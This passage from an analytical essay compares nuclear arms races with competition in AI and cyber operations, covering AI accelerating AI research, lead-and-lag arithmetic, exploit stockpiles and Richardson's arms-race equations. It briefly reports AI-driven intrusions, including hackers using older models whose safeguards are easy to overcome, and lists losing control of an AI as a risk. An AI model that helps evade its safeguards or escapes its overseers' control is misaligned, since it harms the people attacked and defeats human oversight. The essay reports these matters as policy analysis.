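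Glaser and Fetter conclude that the United States kept spending heavily on destroying Soviet forces long after it had any realistic prospect of meaningfully limiting damage to itself. They thought the goal less clearly impossible against China, which in 2016 had only about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, but advised against it anyway. They argued that China could defeat the effort with mobile missiles, and that in a crisis its leaders might fire early for fear of losing their weapons. Green and Long answered that damage limitation would be far more feasible in a long race than Glaser and Fetter suggested, and could make a vital contribution to American strategy. China's arsenal is now much larger, which weakens Green and Long's case. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Russian and Chinese forces are, and will remain, survivable enough to defeat any damage-limiting attack.

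The Cold War record favors Glaser and Fetter's side of this argument. Twenty years of improvements in accuracy and submarine tracking brought the United States closer to a disarming strike than outsiders knew, but not close enough for any president to rely on one. Glaser now accepts that the theory of the nuclear revolution needs qualifying, because it assumed that a superpower could easily stay confident of its ability to retaliate, while the Soviet Union had to work to maintain that confidence.

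### A difference of degree from AI

The Cold War record weakens the argument that nuclear weapons differ from AI because a state can have enough of them. The number of warheads that would survive a first strike depended on the rival's accuracy, sensors and submarines, so nuclear advantage was partly relative and always open to challenge. The United States also kept racing when its own ability to retaliate was secure, which shows that having enough weapons to retaliate does not stop a race if a government wants them for other purposes too. If AI turned out to have a similar point of sufficiency, states might race past it for the same reasons.

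The remaining difference is how much a state must do to offset its rival's progress. In the earlier example of two countries with 2,000 warheads each, the one that fell behind never needed more than about one new missile for every eight warheads its rival had bought. The Soviet Union was behind in accuracy and submarine warfare for much of the 1970s and 1980s but never lost the ability to destroy the United States. AI would differ sharply from nuclear weapons if a state that fell equally far behind could not keep itself safe with similarly little effort.

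Small nuclear powers also show that racing was not inevitable. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of several critics of the nuclear revolution, observes that competitive pressures do not affect all nuclear states equally. Green admits that his theory cannot explain why China was content with so few weapons during the Cold War. He wrote in 2021 that the theory would be wrong about China if the country stopped well short of being able to destroy the United States as a society. China's buildup since then fits his theory better than its earlier restraint did.

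## Advantages that build on themselves

Delay would be much more dangerous with AI than with warheads if each advance in AI made the next one easier, because a country would fall further behind while it waited to respond. The argument that no state can ever have enough AI depends largely on this possibility.

### Cumulative resources

In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a resource cumulative if having it helps a state protect or acquire other resources. The cost of extracting and policing the resource is subtracted from that benefit. A conquered province that takes more soldiers to police than its revenue can pay for is negative-cumulative, and leaves its conqueror weaker.

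Van Evera took the idea from Robert Dahl, who applied it to politics within a country. Where voting is public, a landlord can threaten to evict tenants who vote against him. Land then brings political power, which the landlord can use to protect his land. A secret ballot weakens the connection between land and political power.

Cumulative resources, which help a state gain more resources, make small disputes between states dangerous. A government that expects a small loss this year to cause a larger one next year has to resist as if the larger loss were at stake, and its rival has the same reason to press on. In the 1930s, German and Japanese leaders believed that an enemy blockade could cripple their economies, and they wanted empires that would make them self-sufficient. American leaders opposed them partly because they expected conquered industry to make Germany and Japan even stronger.

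That expectation was sound, at least for Germany. Van Evera relies on Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which calculated what Germany extracted from the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Norway, Denmark and the Czech lands, after subtracting the cost of occupation. Germany took an average of 33 percent of these countries' prewar output, compared with the 52 percent it mobilised at home in its first four full years of war. One conquest also helped with the next, as three of the ten armoured divisions that led the attack on France in 1940 used vehicles taken from Czechoslovakia.

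Van Evera doubts that this would work as well today. A conqueror could run a coal mine at gunpoint, but to keep skilled workers from organising, it would have to take away the computers, journals and foreign contacts that make them productive.

Nuclear warheads are hardly cumulative, since owning them does little to help a country build more. Reactors produce plutonium no faster for a country that already has 5,000 warheads, and an existing arsenal contributes mainly test data to the next warhead. The exception was the early American lead, which Washington could have used to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Van Evera notes that more American officials called for preventive war in those years than people now remember, but no president ordered one. Once both sides could retaliate, neither could use extra warheads to gain anything that would help it build more. Van Evera argues that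 nuclear weapons also made other resources less cumulative, because a state that can destroy any attacker can lose a coalfield or a distant base and remain secure.

He also thinks governments usually overestimate cumulativity. During the Cold War, many American officials feared that if one poor country became communist, its neighbours would follow, and the United States fought in Vietnam partly for that reason. The evidence suggests they greatly exaggerated the danger. AI differs from territory, but this record is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that a small lead will grow.

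### How AI could produce more AI

AI could help its owner get more AI in at least four ways. The most discussed is that AI can do AI research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* describes a test in which each new Claude model tries to make training software run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and an unreleased model reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

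AI companies also use their revenue to buy chips, which they use to train better models and serve more customers. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But much of the acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total.

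Customers can provide an AI company with data as well as money. If a programmer rejects a model's suggestion and writes something else, the company may be able to train the next model on the correction. Such data helps most with the kinds of work that customers already do, and less with problems that nobody has tried to solve with AI.

Finally, a model that is good at breaking into computers could steal a rival's research. A copied model works as well for the thief as for the owner if the thief has the chips to run it. But the leading country has less to gain from theft because its rivals' models are worse than its own, so theft is more likely to shorten a lead than to extend it.

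A country would still have to turn a lead in AI into national power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, argues that even AGI would not automatically make a country more powerful. It would have to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The paper suggests five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects.

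Economic growth is the most clearly cumulative advantage, since a richer country can buy more chips. Influence over information could also be cumulative if it won foreign customers for a country's AI companies. New weapons would extend the lead only if their owner used them to hold its rival back. Losing control of an AI would reduce the lead, and the country that had gone fastest might be the first to suffer. The political effects could extend or reduce the lead. For example, a government facing unrest over lost jobs might have to slow down.

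### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI doing AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

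The published part of the case depends mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

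Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR took no payment and could publish its main conclusions, so the claim of a doubling is probably more than company promotion. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about how much of the acceleration AI itself caused, which is the most important point here.

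Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much AI must be helping. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. She then assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

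rate of discovery = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve.

If she is right, a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress, and doubling it again would take at least another fourfold increase. Cotra nevertheless thinks that progress could accelerate very quickly, since each better model can supply more of the labour. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The loop strengthens if AI labour grows faster than the problems get harder, and fades otherwise. One year of data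 is too little to show which will happen.

AI models also show signs of weakness in work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal company data. The forecasts implied that models could reliably do tasks 33 times as long as those they managed in practice at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Choosing which research to pursue is also hard to grade, so it could hold back the loop even while coding gets much faster.

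METR compared Anthropic's models with the company's earlier ones, but a race depends on whether the leader is speeding up more than its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Neither explanation shows whether the American lead over China is growing.

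### When a lead grows

Suppose a leading country scores 200 on some measure of AI capability and a follower scores 100, which was the leader's score 12 months earlier. The lead over the next three years depends on how each country's capability grows.

| | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Ratio | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every year | 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 | 12 months |
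| Growth rises with each country's own capability | 12,000 | 2,400 | 5.0 | 12 months |
| Leader triples every year, follower doubles | 5,400 | 800 | 6.8 | 21 months |
| Both double, and copying halves the lag every year | 1,600 | 1,467 | 1.1 | 1.5 months |

If both countries double every year, the gap between them grows from 100 points to 800, but the ratio and the lag stay the same. When the leader grows steadily, the lag in months is

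lag = 12 × log(A/B) / log(G)

where A and B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower, and G is the number by which the leader's capability multiplies each year.

In the second row, AI helps to make more AI. A country doubles in the year after it reaches 100, triples in the year after 200, quadruples after 600 and quintuples after 2,400. The leader's advantage grows from 2:1 to 5:1, which in a simple ratio contest would raise its chance of winning from 67 to 83 percent. But the follower stays exactly 12 months behind, because it goes through the same stages a year later.

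So AI that speeds up AI research does not by itself lengthen a lead in months. The lead grows only if the leader has another advantage that the follower does not gain on reaching the same level, as in the third row. Computing power is the most likely one, since a country with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher. Customers are another, because each contract the leader wins is lost to the follower.

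A constant lag can therefore hide a growing advantage. It can also overstate the military advantage, because a fivefold lead on a benchmark need not mean a fivefold lead in war, let alone one large enough to disarm a nuclear rival.

### The gaps so far

Most published comparisons measure the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of the best proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

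Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months, a figure from the research group Epoch AI. It adds that the gap resets with every round of releases, which may explain some of the difference from Raschka's figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a wider gap in cybersecurity, so a country that is three months behind in general is not necessarily three months behind in everything.

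Whether the lag is shrinking is less clear. Using METR's data, which measures tasks by how long they take a person, Mozilla estimated that the length of the longest tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But according to Newsroom America, METR originally found a doubling time of four months for leading models, and at that rate open models would barely be gaining.

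Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can compare models across several years, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. For instance, once every good model gets nearly full marks on a test, the gap between models can look closed when it is not.

The gap between open and closed models is also only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Ergo is American, and American companies have better models that they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Comparisons of public models therefore probably make China look closer than it is.

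The difference in computing power is much larger. Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That compares only two sites, so it does not show the ratio between the two countries' total computing power.

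The United States has roughly five times as much computing power as China, but its published models have so far been ahead by months rather than years. That is hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop in which the country with more chips steadily pulls away. The extra computing power may affect how widely each country can use its models more than how good the models are. China might match an American model within months but still be able to run far fewer copies of its own.

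### Copying and theft

Followers keep up partly because they do not have to repeat the leader's work. A published paper can spare them many failed experiments. Followers can also send many questions to the leader's model and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This takes far fewer resources than discovering how to produce good answers, although it works less well for skills that the answers do not reveal.

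Espionage could help a follower more, because it can provide the model itself or the methods behind it. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Anthropic refuses to publish details that might help its competitors, which suggests that it also thinks information alone can erode a lead.

A company that sells access to its best model earns money for chips but also lets rivals learn from the model. Keeping the model secret protects it but gives up that revenue. Two of the ways an AI advantage might build on itself are therefore partly in conflict. A government could ease the conflict by paying the company to keep the model secret, but it would have to replace a great deal of private revenue.

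Cheap copies weaken the revenue loop too. Mozilla found that the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on one index, at 60 percent of the price. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that such models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading companies' profits. Those profits would otherwise pay for part of the next lead. Even without cheap copies, a lead in AI lasts only while the leader keeps improving.

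### Whether invention or adoption matters more

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a few months' lead in the best models would matter much to national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power when a country spreads them through its whole economy. This spread takes decades and depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can apply the technology than on famous inventors.

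Ding's main example is the United States before the First World War. Germany led in the chemical industry, one of the most advanced of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised production across many American industries, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. His example from the late twentieth century is Japan, which dominated much of consumer electronics. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but American firms were better at adopting computers throughout the economy.

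If AI follows this pattern, the advantage of being first to a new model builds on itself much less than it appears to, and a government that pursues the best model at the expense of training people and adopting AI may have the wrong goal. Segal reports that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope adoption will matter at least as much as invention. CNAS finds that China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, although AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda.

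Ding's cases are about economic power over several decades, so they are a weaker guide to a military advantage that might require only one organisation to adopt the technology. An intelligence agency can start using a better model for finding software flaws without waiting for the rest of the economy. Machine tools helped to make better machine tools, but they could not design them or teach people to use them. AI might do both, which would shorten the delay that Ding's argument depends on.

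Factories and armies would still change slowly, as Fearon argued. For most kinds of national power, Ding's argument therefore seems stronger than the fear that a three-month lead will compound into dominance. It is weakest for AI research itself, where the people who build the technology are also its first users and Anthropic's engineers have already adopted it.

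## Advantages that expire: the case of cyber operations

An advantage that doesn't build on itself can still keep a state racing if the state has to keep replacing it as it wears out. Governments already compete this way in cyber operations, which include breaking into others' computers to spy or do damage, and keeping intruders out of their own. No government has so many ways into its rivals' networks that it can stop looking for more, because most of them will eventually stop working.

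### How a way in stops working

A vulnerability is a programming mistake that weakens security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day vulnerability has no released fix, so an exploit for it works even against a target who installs every update on time.

An exploit can stop working because someone else reports the flaw it relies on and the software's maker patches it. A programmer may also remove the flaw by accident while rewriting the code around it. Or the attacker may reveal the flaw by using it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, relied on four zero-day vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software. It spread to computers outside the plant, security researchers discovered it in 2010, and Microsoft then patched all four vulnerabilities.

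An exploit can still work after its first use. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains that the victim has to notice the attack, find the flaw, study the weapon, and then write and install a patch. Until then, the attacker can use the exploit again, against the same target or others. Even so, the political scientist Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in kind as well as degree, because their ability to do harm is so temporary.

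The best data on how long exploits last come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A private group of exploit developers provided the records. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after someone found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile. The developers took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit.

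A steady 5.7 percent a year would imply an average life of about 17 years, so the two figures do not describe a single constant rate. The 5.7 percent is a median of yearly figures that varied widely, and it probably understates rediscovery. Ablon (2017) acknowledges in conference slides that the study compared private data with public data, so if a Chinese or Russian agency had found one of the flaws and kept it secret, the study would have counted it as undiscovered.

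These numbers made stockpiling look sensible. If rediscovery is rare and flaws live long, Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, American officials deciding in good faith whether to disclose the National Security Agency's flaws would rarely vote to do so. But a stockpile of exploits needs constant topping up. Suppose a state finds r new exploits a year, and each lasts L years on average with the same risk of loss every year. The stock S then settles at

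S = r × L

The table applies this to a state that wants to keep 100 working exploits. The first two lifetimes are Ablon and Bogart's averages, and the third is hypothetical.

| Average life of an exploit | New exploits needed each year | Left one year after the search stops | Time for an equally active rival to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (whole sample) | 14 | 87 | 4.8 years |
| 1.4 years (bought from outsiders) | 71 | 49 | 12 months |
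| 6 months | 200 | 14 | 4 months |

The last column assumes that both states find new exploits at the same rate. The state with the larger stock loses more of them each year, so the gap shrinks even if its rival works no harder. A state that finds exploits twice as fast as its rival will end up with twice as many, but no more. Smeets concludes that the temporary nature of cyberweapons benefits great powers, which is plausible, since they can afford to keep searching. But their lead does not grow by itself, and they have to keep paying for the search to maintain it.

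### Persistent engagement

US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, built a strategy called persistent engagement on this kind of contest. Its 2018 vision statement accepted that no capability stays effective indefinitely and no advantage is permanent. It proposed to contest adversaries continuously instead of waiting to respond to a serious attack. In an NDU Press article (2019), the command argued that a force confined to "sporadic reconnaissance" was much less likely to disrupt hostile plots.

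Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, who had helped to develop the idea, set out the full argument in *Cyber Persistence Theory* in 2022. They start from the fact that computer networks are interconnected, which puts states in constant contact. A government's networks are always within reach of foreign hackers, whereas two armies can spend years on either side of a border without making contact.

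Their second premise is that the technology is always changing, available to everyone and inherently open to uses its owners never intended, according to slides from a talk on the theory published by the research company NSI (2023). Each new program or device may remove some weaknesses and create others. Security therefore depends on keeping the initiative, since a state that pauses lets its rivals choose where the next contest happens. Keeping the initiative here means anticipating how others could exploit one's own weaknesses while being ready to exploit theirs.

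The theory also holds that states use cyberspace mostly to take things and seldom to coerce. A hacker who copies a company's designs demands nothing, and by the time the victim finds out, if it ever does, the theft is a fait accompli. Fischerkeller and colleagues argue that such campaigns can add up to a strategic gain without amounting to armed conflict.

They conclude that threats are a poor way to deter most of this activity. A threat of retaliation is hard to make credible against thousands of small intrusions, none of them worth a war. Cyberweapons are also awkward to threaten with, because a state that reveals an exploit shows its target what to repair. China, by contrast, could parade its new missiles in 2025 without making them less effective.

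The first premises are strong, and they establish that cyber security takes continuous effort, but not that the effort has to be offensive. A state could respond to constant contact by constantly patching and monitoring its own networks. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) call better defence essential but not sufficient to reverse what they see as an American loss of relative advantage. How much defence alone would achieve is mostly an empirical question, and the British evidence from 2026 suggests that it would achieve a lot.

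### Escalation, evidence and strategic value

Constantly operating inside a rival's networks might provoke the rival into more intrusions of its own. Jason Healey of Columbia University warned in 2019 that persistent engagement could worsen the conflict it was supposed to reduce. The victim of an intrusion often cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. This confusion would be especially dangerous in systems that control nuclear weapons.

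Michael Fischerkeller, interviewed on The Cyberlaw Podcast (2022), put much less weight on escalation than on faits accomplis. In his view, states gain so much below the level of armed conflict that they have good reason to stay there. The record has supported him so far. The Carnegie Endowment's *New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022) notes that American policymakers prepared for "Pearl Harbor-like" attacks, while their adversaries waged long campaigns of spying, theft and disinformation that did too little damage to justify an armed response. But for most of that period the United States had not adopted persistent engagement, so the record is weaker evidence about what happens when both sides are constantly on the offensive.

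There is little evidence that the strategy works. A Cyber Command general said it was succeeding, according to the Defense Department's *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says*, but outsiders can see few of the operations, and nobody can count the attacks they may have prevented. Deterrence has the same problem. *Beyond Punishment*, a critique of deterrence in cyberspace, argues that no one can verify or falsify the claim that it works.

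One operation that became public had a modest effect. In autumn 2020 Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a large network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, but the operators started to recover within days. Supporters of persistent engagement can answer that the strategy is meant to keep an adversary busy, not to defeat it permanently. That is fair, but then it is hard to say what result would count against the strategy.

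Some critics doubt that cyber attacks matter much. According to Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, past operations often look messier and less successful than media coverage suggests, and many states struggle to build a military cyber force at all. Even Stuxnet only delayed Iran, which replaced the damaged centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

The best reply to the critics is that spies keep a stolen design even after the victim fixes the vulnerability they used. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft, including the C-17 transport. An air force that saves years of development with such data keeps that benefit long after the exploit stops working. The critics therefore seem right about most sabotage, because victims can repair the damage, but wrong about theft.

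### Faster discovery for attackers and defenders

AI has made flaws much cheaper to find since Ablon and Bogart wrote. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which its cyber model found and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The model also built working exploits, at a cost of about $1,280 per flaw (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). One of the developers in RAND's sample would have needed 57 years to write 948 exploits at 22 days each. All 948 flaws let someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it, so an attacker would still need another way to get that initial access.

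AI has also made it much more likely that two people will find the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the Linux kernel's security reports, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the team received between five and ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Duplicates, which he said had never happened before, now arrived daily. Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that the project now generally treats flaws that researchers find with AI as public from the start, because secrecy brings little benefit if anyone with common tools can find them.

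These duplicates are flaws that widely available tools can find, whereas RAND's sample came from specialists working in private, so they do not show that every secret flaw will now be found within days. Only a third of the flaws in OpenAI's run were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. OpenAI also found that stronger models discover more vulnerabilities. A state with the best model may therefore know of some flaws that its rivals do not, but perhaps only until their models catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, which gives a rough idea of how long that might take.

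Defenders have used the new tools on a large scale. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*) and about 1,090 in November (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. When he spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

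Three weeks later, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks, and the frameworks generate so much network activity that defenders can easily detect them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

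The attackers did not need the latest models. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker simply asked the model to find a way in. The model found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the same analyst, at a security conference in November, described hackers using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. A small lead in AI would have made little difference to a victim like the healthcare organisation, which needed to fix a familiar kind of flaw.

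The finding covers the attackers active in autumn 2026, many of whom had modest tools. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that nobody had planted a flaw in the exercise for the models to find. The NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours. Good practice may have to become much faster if attackers get models like these.

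Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. An attacker's program can tell whether an exploit worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's program has no such clear signal, and it acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Someone therefore has to weigh each step (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Outages in the United States that autumn suggest that Chismon is right, since Johnson says mass patching appears to have partly caused them. His argument applies less to unreleased software, because its makers can test a repair before anyone depends on it.

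Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Whether flaws build up again afterwards depends on the same formula as before, in which the number of flaws in use equals the number programmers add each year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts. If AI doubled the flow of new flaws but cut their average life to a quarter, the total would halve. Defenders could then become much safer, but they would have to keep finding and fixing flaws at the new pace. Some flaws, which Ablon and Bogart call "immortal", would remain even then because nobody maintains the software that contains them.

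### Perishable and cumulative parts of an AI lead

AI offers both perishable and cumulative advantages, and both give a state a reason to keep competing. A state that falls behind in a perishable advantage can recover by matching its rival's effort, because the rival's old gains are disappearing, so a bad year sets the state back but is seldom decisive. Matching the effort may not be enough when the advantage is cumulative, because the rival's old gains help produce new ones.

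Specific exploits are the part of a cyber advantage that expires fastest. If an AI company or agency finds a thousand of them, its head start begins to shrink at once, and if others can run similar models, it shrinks faster than it would have in 2017. Replacing exploits has also become cheaper. At OpenAI's cost per flaw, the 200 new exploits a year in the last row of the table would cost about $256,000, although a real arsenal would also need other kinds, which are probably harder.

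A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, do not decay, so a model from 2024 can still break into the computers of people who neglect their updates. But its military value falls as rivals train better models and careful defenders fix every vulnerability it can find. Weights are cumulative only to the extent that a model helps to build its successor, and a thief can copy them.

Chips lose value more slowly, over several years, as more efficient ones come on the market. In the meantime, their owner can use them to earn money for more chips and to run the experiments behind the next model. A rival also cannot copy them over a network. Computing power is the part of an AI lead most likely to become entrenched.

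Skills fall somewhere between chips and exploits in how long they last. A team that can no longer use one flaw still knows how to look for another, and it gets better with practice. But techniques go out of date. Ablon's slides show that new protections introduced around 2007 led exploit developers to target a different kind of memory error. Experts also leave or retire, and AI is making some of their skill available to people who never learned it, like the hacker in Argentina.

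A cumulative lead can sustain a perishable one. A country with five times as many chips as its rival could run five times as many copies of the same model to search for flaws. It might not find five times as many flaws, since the copies would often find the same ones, but it could replace expired exploits faster than its rival for as long as its lead in chips lasted. The short life of exploits keeps a lead in cyber operations from becoming permanent by itself, but it does not erode a lead in chips.

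## What drives an arms race: rivals or domestic interests

A country that fears falling behind has a reason to race, whether its advantages accumulate or expire. But it may also build weapons because a contractor needs work, or AI because investors expect a profit. In those cases, it would keep building even if its rival stopped. If fear of a rival is not the main reason for the spending, the fact that AI advantages are relative cannot explain much of the race.

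### McNamara's action and reaction

In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, Robert McNamara gave the classic account of how rivals drive an arms race. He argued that, whatever the superpowers intended, a nuclear buildup by either one, or even a realistic prospect of one, would set off a reaction by the other (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, *Action, Reaction*, 2014). His example was missile defence. If the United States built a heavy system across the country, he said, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, press release, *18 September 1967*, 1967).

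Caution made the reactions larger. McNamara told his audience that planners had to prepare for the "worst plausible case", and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He had gone further in private in December 1962, when he advised President Kennedy to buy "twice what any reasonable person would say is required". He was responding more to uncertainty than to anything the Soviet Union had done.

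McNamara's 1967 speech made the idea of action and reaction famous, but it is also good evidence for domestic pressure. He ended it by announcing a light missile defence against China, though he had opposed deploying the Nike-X system. A U.S. State Department account records that he expected Congress to "crucify" him for testifying against a full version. In the speech he also warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry: once a weapon works, people press from many directions to buy more of it than is prudent.

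### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, had begun to put the same idea into mathematics while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms are growing. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms. The term −ax is fatigue, which is how much the cost of its existing arms slows that growth. The constant g is grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival, and g is negative if the country is content. The second country's corresponding constants are l, b and h.

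The race settles down if ab is greater than kl, or equivalently if (k/a) × (l/b) < 1. The ratio k/a is the number of weapons the first country eventually adds for each one its rival adds, and l/b is the same ratio for the rival. If each country adds half a weapon for every new one on the other side, each round of reactions is smaller than the last, but if each adds more than one, the rounds keep growing.

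Suppose both countries start with 50 units of arms, a and b are 0.4 a year, and g and h are 20 units a year. Only the strength of the reaction differs between the columns.

| Year | Each country's arms if k = l = 0.2 | Each country's arms if k = l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 82 | 212 |
| 10 | 93 | 480 |
| 20 | 99 | 1,647 |

In the stable case, both countries level off at 100. In the runaway case, nothing in the equations stops them. Richardson thought such a race could lead to war, and Smith adds that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy.

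In the equations, absolute weapons and relative advantages differ in how strongly each country reacts to its rival's purchases. In the earlier example of missile silos, a country needed only about one new missile for every eight warheads its rival bought. If both countries respond at that rate, the product of the two rates is 1/64 and the race soon settles. With missiles on submarines that the rival cannot find, the reaction could be close to zero. The need to be able to retaliate should therefore not, by itself, have produced a runaway race between the superpowers.

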